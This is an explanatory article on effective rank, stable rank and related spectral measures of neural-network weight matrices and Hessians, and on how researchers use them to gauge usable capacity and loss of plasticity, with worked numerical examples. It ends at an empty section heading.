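# Effective rank and stable rank of Hessians and weight matrices as measures of usable capacity in neural networks

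## What is usable capacity, and why not just count parameters?

Effective rank and stable rank estimate how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix. Ordinary rank is a whole number that a tiny change to the matrix can alter, whereas effective rank and stable rank change gradually and are little affected by directions that contribute little. Researchers compute these and several related measures for a neural network's weight matrices and for its Hessian, which describes the curvature of the network's error as a function of its weights. They use the results to judge how much of the network's capacity training has used, or how much remains for further learning.

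The obvious measure of capacity is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That count measures raw storage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style language models on random data and found that memorisation levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store roughly 450 megabytes of random data.

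The parameter count is a poor guide for most other purposes. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) give the degenerate example of a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters, which can only output a constant however many parameters it has. They also prove that when a linear model with k parameters is trained on n examples, with n smaller than k, there are k − n directions in which the data leave the parameters exactly as uncertain as before. In their experiments with ResNet18, an image-recognition network, versions wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly kept improving on new images as their width increased, while the number of directions determined by the data fell. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes larger trained models as having fewer effective parameters than smaller ones.

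Nominal size is also a poor guide to how many directions a new task needs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen2.5 language model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers by reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions, again with 13 numbers, reached only 83%, so the number of directions needed depends on the training method as well as the model. Qwen may have met similar problems in its original training, in which case the 13 numbers mostly bring out abilities it already had.

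### Weight matrices, rank and curvature

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a table of parameters called the weight matrix, and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Multiplying by the matrix stretches some directions of the input and shrinks others. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the full list of them is its spectrum. A direction with singular value zero vanishes from the output. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10 contains a million numbers, but its output can vary in only ten directions, and it equals the product of two thin matrices that contain only 20,000 numbers in total.

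Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each parameter, and it describes how those slopes change. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. A direction whose eigenvalue is clearly different from zero is called a curvature direction. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the rank measures used for weight matrices also apply to it.

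A network with two weights is a simple example. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the loss and gradient are both zero, and every entry of the 2×2 Hessian is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction in which both weights grow together. Moving a distance of 0.1 in this direction raises the loss to about 0.011. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction in which one weight grows while the other shrinks by the same amount. Moving the same distance this way hardly changes the product and raises the loss to only 0.0000125. The two parameters therefore give only one direction with curvature. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that, for a product of any number of single weights under squared loss, the Hessian at a global minimum has exactly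 one non-zero eigenvalue.

### Why exact rank is useless for trained networks

The two-by-two matrix of ones has rank 1. Adding 0.001 to one entry raises its rank to 2, although its singular values barely change, from 2 and 0 to about 2.0005 and 0.0005.

Trained weight matrices are full of such small disturbances because training starts from random numbers and only partly overwrites them. According to random matrix theory, a large random matrix with more rows than columns has no zero singular values. *SETOL* (2025) says that well-trained layers of this shape should also have full rank. The exact rank then equals the smaller dimension of the matrix, which is known before training.

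Most of a trained weight matrix's spectrum may be left over from its random initialization. According to *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), the bulk of the singular values still follows a noise distribution after training, and the learned information is in relatively few large ones. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) therefore models the trained matrix as signal plus noise and discards every singular value within the range that noise alone would produce. Other researchers count only the largest singular values that together make up a set share of the total. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this method because counting all non-zero values is sensitive to numerical noise.

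There is some practical evidence that effective rank reflects a model's usable capacity. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) trained language models with a penalty that pushes small singular values towards zero, then reduced the rank of the weight matrices. Reducing the matrices to their effective rank preserved the model's quality, but going further degraded it sharply.

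But small singular values can still be important. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that in some of the transformer matrices it studied, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt performance more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. Any measure that weights a direction by its singular value will miss cases like that.

### Capacity in use and capacity still available

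The phrase "usable capacity" covers two different quantities, and researchers want one of them to be low and the other high.

Capacity in use is the number of directions on which a fitted solution relies. Researchers estimate it from the Hessian, computed on the training data at the end of training. Maddox, Benton and Wilson use the effective dimension, a sum over the Hessian's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue far above a chosen constant adds about one to the sum, representing one parameter determined by the data, and each eigenvalue far below it adds about zero. Relying on fewer directions is supposed to help a network perform well on new data. If most directions are flat, the weights can move along them without changing the predictions, so the network has a much shorter equivalent description, and simple solutions that fit the training data tend to work on new data too. This is usually measured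 by the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data.

This argument applies only when comparing models with the same parameterisation and similar, low training loss, as Maddox and colleagues do. A low count is not an advantage in a network that has failed to fit the data.

Capacity still available is the number of directions, or more loosely the amount of flexibility, that a network has left for learning something else. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) define it by how much error remains after training the network from its current parameters on new targets with a limited budget. This definition doesn't involve a matrix, and under it two networks with identical outputs can have very different capacities.

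The two-weight network outputs zero both when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and when both weights are zero. If the target is 1, one gradient step of size 0.1 from the first setting cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The gradient at the second setting is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

Lyle and colleagues also tested whether training uses up this flexibility. They trained networks on 30 successive sets of artificial targets for the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a fixed training budget for each set. The smaller networks became steadily worse at fitting later targets, but networks with around a million parameters benefited from the earlier training. Having more parameters therefore helped in this experiment, at least over 30 sets.

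Later work connects this kind of capacity to the Hessian. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, measure the Hessian's rank at the start of each new task and interpret it as the number of directions the network has for learning that task. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, likewise speak of "usable curvature directions" at the start of a new task, and on this interpretation having more directions is better.

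It is a hypothesis, though, and does not follow from the definition of the Hessian. When both weights of the small network are zero and the target is 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so it has full rank, but the network still cannot learn by gradient descent.

### The same weights, two Hessians

In these experiments, a network starts each task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one, so the Hessian at the end of one task and the Hessian at the start of the next are computed at the same parameters. Lewandowski and colleagues stress that the Hessian changes at the switch only because the data change.

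In the two-weight network, suppose training has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the target then switches from 1 to 2. The Hessian's eigenvalues change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, so its rank doubles, even though neither weight has changed.

A statement that a network's Hessian has low rank should therefore specify which task's data the Hessian was computed on. The same network can have a low-rank Hessian on the old task's data, which suggests a compact solution to that task, and on the new task's data, which is the warning sign that Lewandowski and colleagues describe.

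Learning the current task may still conflict with being able to learn later ones. Lyle and colleagues point to evidence that training leads networks to map inputs with similar labels to similar internal features. This compression can help on the current task, but it may leave the network less able to distinguish inputs that need different outputs in a later task.

### Plasticity, trainability and forgetting

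Loss of plasticity is the decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. Lewandowski and colleagues measure it by training on a sequence of equally difficult tasks and checking whether the error at the end of each task rises over the sequence. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) draws learning problems at random, trains on them from the current weights, and compares the final loss with what the original weights would have achieved. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) note that a network that has lost plasticity often does worse on a new task than a randomly initialised one given the same training. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) allows that the decline may be temporary, because a network may enter a region where optimisation is slow and later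 leave it.

Trainability is a narrower concept, measuring how much further gradient steps from given parameters reduce the loss on a given task. Wang and colleagues express it as the fraction of the starting loss that k steps remove. After the switch to a target of 2, one step of size 0.1 reduces the two-weight network's loss from 0.5 to about 0.312, or by about 38%. They divide by the starting loss because a network already close to a solution has little loss left to remove, so an absolute figure would make it look untrainable.

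*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes a network's trainability from its ability to generalise. A network cannot adapt if its updates no longer have any effect, but even if it still fits its latest data, the improvement may not carry over to unseen cases. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that some papers on plasticity study training loss and others study generalisation. Results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

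Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new skills, whether or not it retains old ones. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it had already learned.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, isolated language models' ability to learn. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

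All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding vocabulary embeddings), eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. Doubling the parameters less than doubled the amount of training before the decline began. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a higher parameter count delays loss of plasticity but is unlikely to prevent it.

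## How are stable rank and effective rank defined, and when do they disagree?

Stable rank, effective rank and related measures each summarize a matrix's spectrum as one number, but they weigh large and small singular values differently. For the same matrix, one measure can equal 2 and another 99. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether the rank of a network's weights or Hessian appears to rise or fall.

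A 100 by 100 matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths along the other 99 unchanged has one singular value of 10, 99 singular values of 1, and an exact rank of 100. If the matrix is also symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, its eigenvalues are the same 100 numbers. It could be the Hessian of a network with 100 parameters whose loss curves ten times as strongly along one direction as along each of the other 99.

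### Stable rank

Write the singular values in decreasing order as σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

In the example, the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99. The stable rank is at least 1, because the sum includes σ₁². It is at most the exact rank, because no term in the sum exceeds σ₁², and it equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

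Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, introduced the stable rank, r, under the name "numerical rank". They wanted to approximate matrices too large for a computer's working memory by reading only a random sample of rows, with longer rows more likely to be chosen. They proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of rows needed is of order r log r, regardless of the matrix's dimensions. The best earlier result required on the order of r² rows.

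Their theorem measures error relative to σ₁, which explains why the 99 weaker directions in the example add little to the stable rank. An approximation that missed one of these directions completely would have an error of 1 along it, only 10% of σ₁.

The stable rank also compares typical inputs with the worst case. For a random input of length 1, the example matrix's output has an average squared length of 199/100 = 1.99. For an input of the same length along the strong direction, the squared length is 100. The stable rank is the ratio of the first figure to the second, multiplied by the 100 input dimensions. A low stable rank means that the matrix stretches a few inputs far more than most.

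Stable rank takes the least computation of these measures for a weight matrix. Its numerator, the sum of the squared singular values, equals the sum of the squared entries, so it can be computed in one pass through the matrix. The denominator requires only the largest singular value, σ₁, which takes less computation to find than all the singular values, as kexue.fm's *Effective Rank of a Matrix* notes.

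### Effective rank

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) starts from a problem in signal processing, where engineers often look for parameter values that reduce a matrix's rank. Exact rank is a whole number, so standard optimisation methods cannot lower it gradually. Engineers usually minimised the smallest singular value instead, but this method is very sensitive to noise and does not account for the rest of the spectrum.

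Their alternative first scales the singular values to sum to one, giving shares pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σₙ). It then treats these shares like probabilities and computes their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ), effective rank = e^H

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. In the example, the large singular value has a share of 10/109 and each of the others has a share of 1/109. The entropy is log 109 − (10/109) log 10, or about 4.48, so the effective rank is about 88.

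The effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank. Each share pᵢ is between 0 and 1, so each term −pᵢ log pᵢ is at least 0. H is therefore at least 0, and the effective rank e^H is at least 1. If the exact rank is k, then k singular values are nonzero, and H is the average of log(1/pᵢ) over them, weighted by their shares. Because the logarithm is concave, H is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of 1/pᵢ. That average is p₁/p₁ + … + pₖ/pₖ = k, so H is at most log k and the effective rank is at most k. It equals k only when the k singular values are equal.

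Roy and Vetterli interpret the effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions, building on a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. Take R independent random vectors whose variances along the matrix's principal directions are its singular values, and form every product of one component from each vector. In the example, each vector has 100 components, so the products form a table of 100^R numbers. This table is also a sum of 100^R uncorrelated terms, one for each way of picking a principal direction for every vector. Each term's share of the total variance is the product of the shares pᵢ of its R chosen directions.

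Some of these terms are much larger than others, so an approximation can keep only the K largest. As R grows, the error can shrink to zero with a K whose R-th root approaches the effective rank. In the example, about 88^R of the 100^R terms matter, equivalent to 88 of the 100 directions per vector.

The matrix has the same entropy as one with about 88 equal singular values. This figure is an average over long products. It does not mean that 88 directions are important and 12 are unimportant, since 99 of the matrix's directions are equally strong.

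*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) describes the effective rank of a hidden layer as the number of units that can produce the layer's output. That is true of exact rank but only loosely true of effective rank. In the example, the 88 largest singular values make up 89% of the total, and keeping only those would lose 12 directions as strong as most of those kept. Effective rank can still be a practical guide to how far a model will compress, as Andriianov and colleagues found for language models.

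Computing the entropy requires every singular value, and the usual methods for finding them in an m by n matrix take a number of operations proportional to mn times the smaller of m and n. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is on the order of a billion operations, compared with a million to add up the squared entries. Prakash and colleagues, who reward high effective rank of a layer's activations during training, limit this computation by using small batches of activations and updating the reward only every several steps.

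### Threshold rank and epsilon-rank

The threshold rank is the smallest number of leading singular values whose sum reaches a set share of the total, usually 99%. In the example, 99% of the total is 107.91. The 10 and 97 of the ones add up to 107, and one more brings the sum to 108, so the threshold rank is 99. It ranges from 1 to the exact rank and tells us how many directions an approximation must keep to retain 99% of the total.

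The threshold rank depends on the chosen share, and at 90% it falls to 90 in the example. Another objection, raised on kexue.fm, is that a threshold discards directions even when none is weaker than the others. For example, a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values has a threshold rank of 990 at a 99% share.

*Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a 99% rule and calls the result "approximate rank". It applies the rule to tables of the values that a reinforcement-learning system assigns to actions in different situations. For a pendulum-balancing task, a table with 2,500 rows and 1,000 columns had an approximate rank of 7.

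Yang and colleagues apply the threshold to the squared singular values, which can save computation. The sum of these squares equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so a program can compute the leading singular values one at a time and stop when their squares reach 99% of the total. With unsquared values, it generally needs the whole spectrum to find the total.

Epsilon-rank is the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cut-off ε. The example has an epsilon-rank of 100 with a cut-off of 0.5, 1 with a cut-off of 2, and 0 with a cut-off of 20. None of the other measures can be 0 for a nonzero matrix. Even counting the eigenvalues above the cut-off takes a lot of computation for a large Hessian.

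Epsilon-rank is also the only one of these measures that changes when the matrix is multiplied by a positive constant. The others depend on ratios, so the constant cancels. If the loss is multiplied by 0.1, the example's eigenvalues become 1 and 0.1, and its epsilon-rank at a cut-off of 0.5 drops from 100 to 1.

A cut-off relative to the largest singular value avoids this problem. Matlab's rank function uses such a cut-off, set just high enough to exclude rounding errors. In the example, the cut-off is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so Matlab returns a rank of 100.

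Sometimes, though, the absolute size is what matters. Prakash and colleagues derive a cut-off from the training budget. They study a linearised network with squared-error loss and use the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix, the matrix of inner products between the output gradients of different training examples. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, K steps of gradient descent with learning rate η multiply the error by (1 − ηλ)^K. They call a direction fast if this factor is no larger than a chosen γ, which gives the cut-off

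ε = (1 − γ^(1/K)) / η

Suppose the example is such a Gram matrix, the learning rate is 0.01, and the error must shrink to a thousandth of its initial value. With 1,000 steps, the cut-off is about 0.69 and all 100 directions count. With 100 steps on the same matrix, the cut-off is about 6.7 and only one direction counts, because training cannot finish learning the other 99 in that time.

Sensitivity to scale is useful here because shrinking the eigenvalues at a fixed learning rate slows learning. This justification applies only when the budget determines the cut-off. Prakash and colleagues instead use a fixed cut-off of 0.03 when they plot epsilon-rank for the Hessians of ordinary networks on a sequence of image-classification tasks. MacKay's effective dimension also depends on a chosen constant, but its cut-off is gradual.

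### The trace ratio and the family it belongs to

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue gives another measure between 1 and the exact rank. In the example, this measure is 109/10 = 10.9.

Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call this ratio the intrinsic dimension. It comes from random matrix theory, where it replaces the full dimension in error estimates. One application is estimating a covariance matrix, which records how several quantities vary together, from random samples. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is proportional to the intrinsic dimension, so a covariance matrix like the example needs about as many as one with equal variance in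 11 directions. The ratio is easy to compute when the diagonal is available, since only the largest eigenvalue takes more work.

Ipsen and Saibaba place the trace ratio and the stable rank in one family, the p-stable ranks:

p-stable rank = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + … + σₙ^p) / σ₁^p

Setting p = 2 gives the stable rank, and p = 1 gives the trace ratio for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Setting p = 0 gives the exact rank, because each nonzero singular value counts once. For the example, the p-stable rank is 1 + 99/10^p, which is 100 at p = 0, 10.9 at p = 1, and 1.99 at p = 2. The p-stable rank never increases with p, because a higher power shrinks the smaller singular values relative to the largest.

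Effective rank is outside this family, but it always lies between the trace ratio and the exact rank. The entropy is an average of log(1/pᵢ), and the smallest value in that average is log(1/p₁), which comes from the largest singular value. The effective rank is therefore at least 1/p₁, which is the trace ratio. The full order is stable rank ≤ trace ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ exact rank. kexue.fm argues that the entropy formula and the trace ratio give similar results, but in the example they differ by a factor of eight.

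### How far apart the measures can be

The table shows what happens when the largest of 100 singular values changes and the other 99 stay at 1, except in the last column, where each singular value is half the one before.

| Measure | Largest is 1 | Largest is 10 | Largest is 100 | Each half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold rank (99%) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
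| Threshold rank on squares | 99 | 99 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 88.2 | 19.7 | 4.0 |
| Entropy formula on squares | 100 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Trace ratio | 100 | 10.9 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.33 |

As the largest singular value grows from 1 to 100, with none of the other 99 directions getting weaker, the stable rank falls from 100 to almost 1 and the effective rank falls from 100 to about 20. The threshold rank does not change.

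When researchers use stable or effective rank to measure capacity, a fall in either may mean that many directions have weakened, or only that one has become much stronger. For a Hessian, the first case means the loss has become flatter in most directions. In the second, the curvature in those directions remains, but one steep direction limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take. Reporting σ₁ along with the rank distinguishes the two cases.

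Large numbers of tiny singular values cause the opposite disagreement. Consider a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999,999 of 0.001. Its stable rank is 1.01 and its trace ratio about 101, but its effective rank is about 920,000. The small values together make up 99% of the total, and the entropy formula depends on how evenly that total is spread. Effective rank therefore does not reliably reveal a few strong directions among many weak, noisy ones. Stable rank does show that a few directions dominate, but it reflects little besides the strongest ones.

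### Small disturbances and larger changes

A tiny disturbance can make the exact rank jump, but Ipsen and Saibaba prove that it cannot do this to the p-stable ranks. Suppose that the disturbance has rank r and that its largest singular value is a fraction δ of the original matrix's, with δ below 1. Then the square root of the new stable rank lies between

(√s − δ√r) / (1 + δ) and (√s + δ√r) / (1 − δ)

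where s is the old stable rank. If noise with a largest singular value of 0.01 affects all 100 directions of the example, δ is 0.001 and r is 100. The stable rank then stays between about 1.96 and 2.02.

The corresponding limits for the trace ratio contain nδ instead of δ√r, where n is the size of the matrix. In the example, they keep the ratio between about 10.8 and 11.0. With a million parameters, the same δ would allow the ratio to change by about a thousand. The trace ratio is continuous, but small errors spread over all the eigenvalues of a very large Hessian can still change it considerably.

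Under larger changes, these quantities break several rules that exact rank obeys. Deleting a column never raises the exact rank. But if the example matrix is diagonal, deleting the column containing the 10 raises its stable rank from 1.99 to 99, because no remaining direction dominates the others.

Adding curvature can likewise lower both the trace ratio and the effective rank. Suppose a Hessian has 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0. Raising the zero eigenvalue to 10 increases the exact rank from 99 to 100, but it lowers the trace ratio from 99 to 10.9 and the effective rank from 99 to about 88. Reading either measure as a literal count of curvature directions would therefore wrongly suggest that the network had lost some.

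Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix does not change its exact rank, but can raise its stable rank to the exact rank or bring it arbitrarily close to 1. For example, shrinking the strong direction of the example by a factor of ten raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 100. Changing the units of a layer's inputs also multiplies its weight matrix by an invertible matrix, so the stable rank of the weight matrix partly reflects how the inputs were scaled. Rotations change neither the stable rank nor the effective rank.

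Roy and Vetterli prove that, for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, the effective rank of a sum of two matrices is no larger than the sum of their effective ranks, as with ordinary rank. Ipsen and Saibaba prove the same for the trace ratio. This bound is not guaranteed for the stable rank of general matrices.

### Why a Hessian needs absolute values

The entropy formula always works on singular values because they are never negative, but a Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, since the loss may curve downwards along some directions. *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (Bekal, Pujari and Kelly, 2025) defines the effective rank of the Hessian by dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues and applying the entropy formula to the results. The definition as printed does not take absolute values.

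If a Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, they sum to 2, so the "shares" are 1.5 and −0.5, and the second has no real logarithm. Skipping that term would give about 0.54, below the smallest possible effective rank of 1. With absolute values, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 1.75.

The two-weight network from the previous section is an even simpler case. When both weights are zero and the target is 1, its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. They sum to zero, so the shares are undefined. Using absolute values instead gives two shares of one half and an effective rank of 2.

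The trace ratio has the same weakness, since positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace. For the two-weight network it would be 0. Stable rank avoids the problem because squaring removes the signs. But these repairs all discard the information in the signs, so an effective rank of 2 cannot distinguish a valley from a saddle, where the loss rises in one direction and falls in another.

### The same names for different formulas

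kexue.fm observes that there is no agreed definition of effective rank, and papers on neural networks bear this out. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) uses the term for a continuous measure between one and the exact rank, which fits Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula. Lewandowski and colleagues use the same term, and even the same abbreviation, "erank", for the 99% threshold rank of the Hessian.

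*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites Yang and colleagues for its definition of "effective rank", although they had called their measure "approximate rank". It also applies the 99% threshold to the singular values rather than to their squares. Lewandowski and colleagues cite both papers and use the version without squares.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization* abbreviates the measure to "srank" in its formula, which may have encouraged others to call it "stable rank". *Plasticine* (2025), which collects measures of plasticity for reinforcement learning, uses that name for the same 99% threshold. Prakash and colleagues also use it for the Hessian measure that Lewandowski and colleagues had called effective rank.

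In mathematics, "stable rank" usually means the ratio of squares. *Using a Non-Commutative Bernstein Bound to Approximate Some Matrix Algorithms* (2011) calls that ratio the "stable, or 'soft' rank". As Ipsen and Saibaba note, it is also called "effective rank" or "numerical rank", but "numerical rank" also refers to counts like Matlab's, which exclude only the singular values close to zero.

Whether a formula uses singular values or their squares can matter as much as which named measure is chosen. In the table, when the largest singular value is 100, the threshold rank is 99 without squares and 1 with them. The entropy formula also has these two versions. According to kexue.fm, both are common, and the version with squares was used for the language model Moonlight.

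The choice of matrix can also square the singular values, even when the formula does not. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* reports the effective rank of a Gram matrix of gradients, whose singular values are the squares of those of the underlying gradient matrix. If the example were the gradient matrix, its effective rank by the entropy formula would be 88, and its Gram matrix would have an effective rank of 20.

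## What does a trained network's Hessian look like, and how is its rank measured?

A trained network's Hessian usually has many eigenvalues close to zero, called the bulk, and a few much larger ones, called outliers. Researchers can find the outliers even in very large networks. The bulk is harder to measure, but both the effective rank and the threshold rank depend on it.

### From toy networks to language models

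In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed every Hessian eigenvalue of small networks. After training, almost all the eigenvalues were near zero and a handful were far larger. They trained networks with about 4,000 parameters to classify points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, one per cluster, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. When they widened a digit-recognition network from 10 hidden units to 70, the top of the spectrum kept its shape, so nearly all the added directions were flat.

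Whether the number of outliers matched the number of classes depended on where they placed the cut-off. For a five-class network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, cutting at the visible bend in the plot gave five outliers. Cutting at the widest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave six, and cutting at the largest ratio between them gave seven.

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same shape in VGG11, an image-recognition network with 28 million parameters, with arguably one outlier per class. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, studied ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, and found that over 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of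 the current batch of examples, kept the largest eigenvalues much closer to the bulk. It does not always remove the outliers, since Papyan's networks used it and still had them.

Eigenvalues near zero can together make up a large share of the spectrum's total absolute value. In one network without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that those in a narrow range around zero contributed almost half. A 99% threshold rank has to include the eigenvalues that make up most of that half, but they have little effect on the stable rank.

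Measurements of language models' Hessians are recent. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found isolated outlier eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and saw very large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text. That estimate condenses 120 billion eigenvalues into about ten points, and they call it only indicative because they do not know the model's training data.

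Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, give indirect evidence that a few Hessian directions dominate in transformers too. They measured how much the loss around a trained solution changes when the training set gains one example. Measuring this change only along the Hessian's leading directions gave practically the same result as measuring it along all directions.

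The number of classes does little to predict the outliers in a language model's Hessian, because the classes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) hypothesizes that the leading directions align with the short and long patterns that predict the next token. It acknowledges that a transformer could mix these patterns or have high-curvature directions unrelated to them.

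### Where the outliers come from

The Hessian is the sum of two parts, and the outliers come from one of them. For a network with a single output f, the chain rule gives the Hessian of the loss ℓ on one example as

ℓ''(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ'(f) ∇²f

Here ∇f and ∇²f are the gradient and Hessian of the output with respect to the parameters, and ℓ' and ℓ'' are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. Averaged over all examples, the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix and the second is the remainder. For squared error, ℓ'' is 1 and ℓ' is the error, the output minus the target.

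The first term has rank 1 for each example, because it contains only one gradient. Suppose 1,000 examples fall into ten classes and all examples in a class have the same output gradient. The Gauss-Newton matrix then has rank at most 10. In a real network, the gradients within a class are similar but not identical, so the matrix has about ten large eigenvalues, and the differences within classes add many small ones.

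*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces the outliers to this kind of class structure in the gradients of a classifier's raw scores. To test this explanation, Papyan subtracted the part of the Gauss-Newton matrix built from class averages. The outliers disappeared, and the remainder supplied most of the bulk. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), outliers are smaller, fewer or absent before training and in networks deliberately trained to perform badly.

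### When the remainder is small

Many estimators drop the remainder, which is harmless only under certain conditions. The remainder is zero if the network fits every example exactly, because every ℓ' is then zero. It is also zero if the outputs depend linearly on the weights, an assumption that *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) takes from the theory of very wide networks. *What's in a Tree?* notes that the remainder is also zero for a model that predicts the true probabilities, because the errors then average to zero over all possible data.

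Sagun and colleagues argued more loosely that, in real networks, the second term should average out near a minimum if the errors are uncorrelated with the outputs' second derivatives. Papyan's measurements contradict this. He found that the term was "never negligible" and could be much larger than the Gauss-Newton matrix late in training.

Negative eigenvalues are further evidence, because the Gauss-Newton matrix has none with the usual losses, so any negative curvature comes from the remainder. Sagun and colleagues saw only small negative eigenvalues after training. On ImageNet, however, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues had almost the same total magnitude as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449). They suspect that the earlier result reflects small datasets, which a network can fit perfectly.

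Errors are usually large at the start of a new task, so the remainder can matter most just when researchers measure the rank. In the two-weight network from the first section, switching the target from 1 to 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 doubled the Hessian's rank, entirely because of the remainder. The output's gradient is (w₂, w₁), so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the 2×2 matrix of ones for either target, and its rank is 1. The remainder is zero when the target is 1, but when the target is 2 the error is −1 and the remainder cancels the off-diagonal entries, leaving the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

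This also applies to large networks. Under squared error or the standard classification loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on the inputs and the network's outputs but not on the labels. If a new task only reassigns labels to the same images, the rank of this matrix cannot change at the switch. Prakash and colleagues call the matrix a faithful proxy for the Hessian. The two are equal for the linearised network in their theory, where the remainder is zero, but the proxy is less reliable for ordinary networks.

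### Exact ranks in deep linear networks

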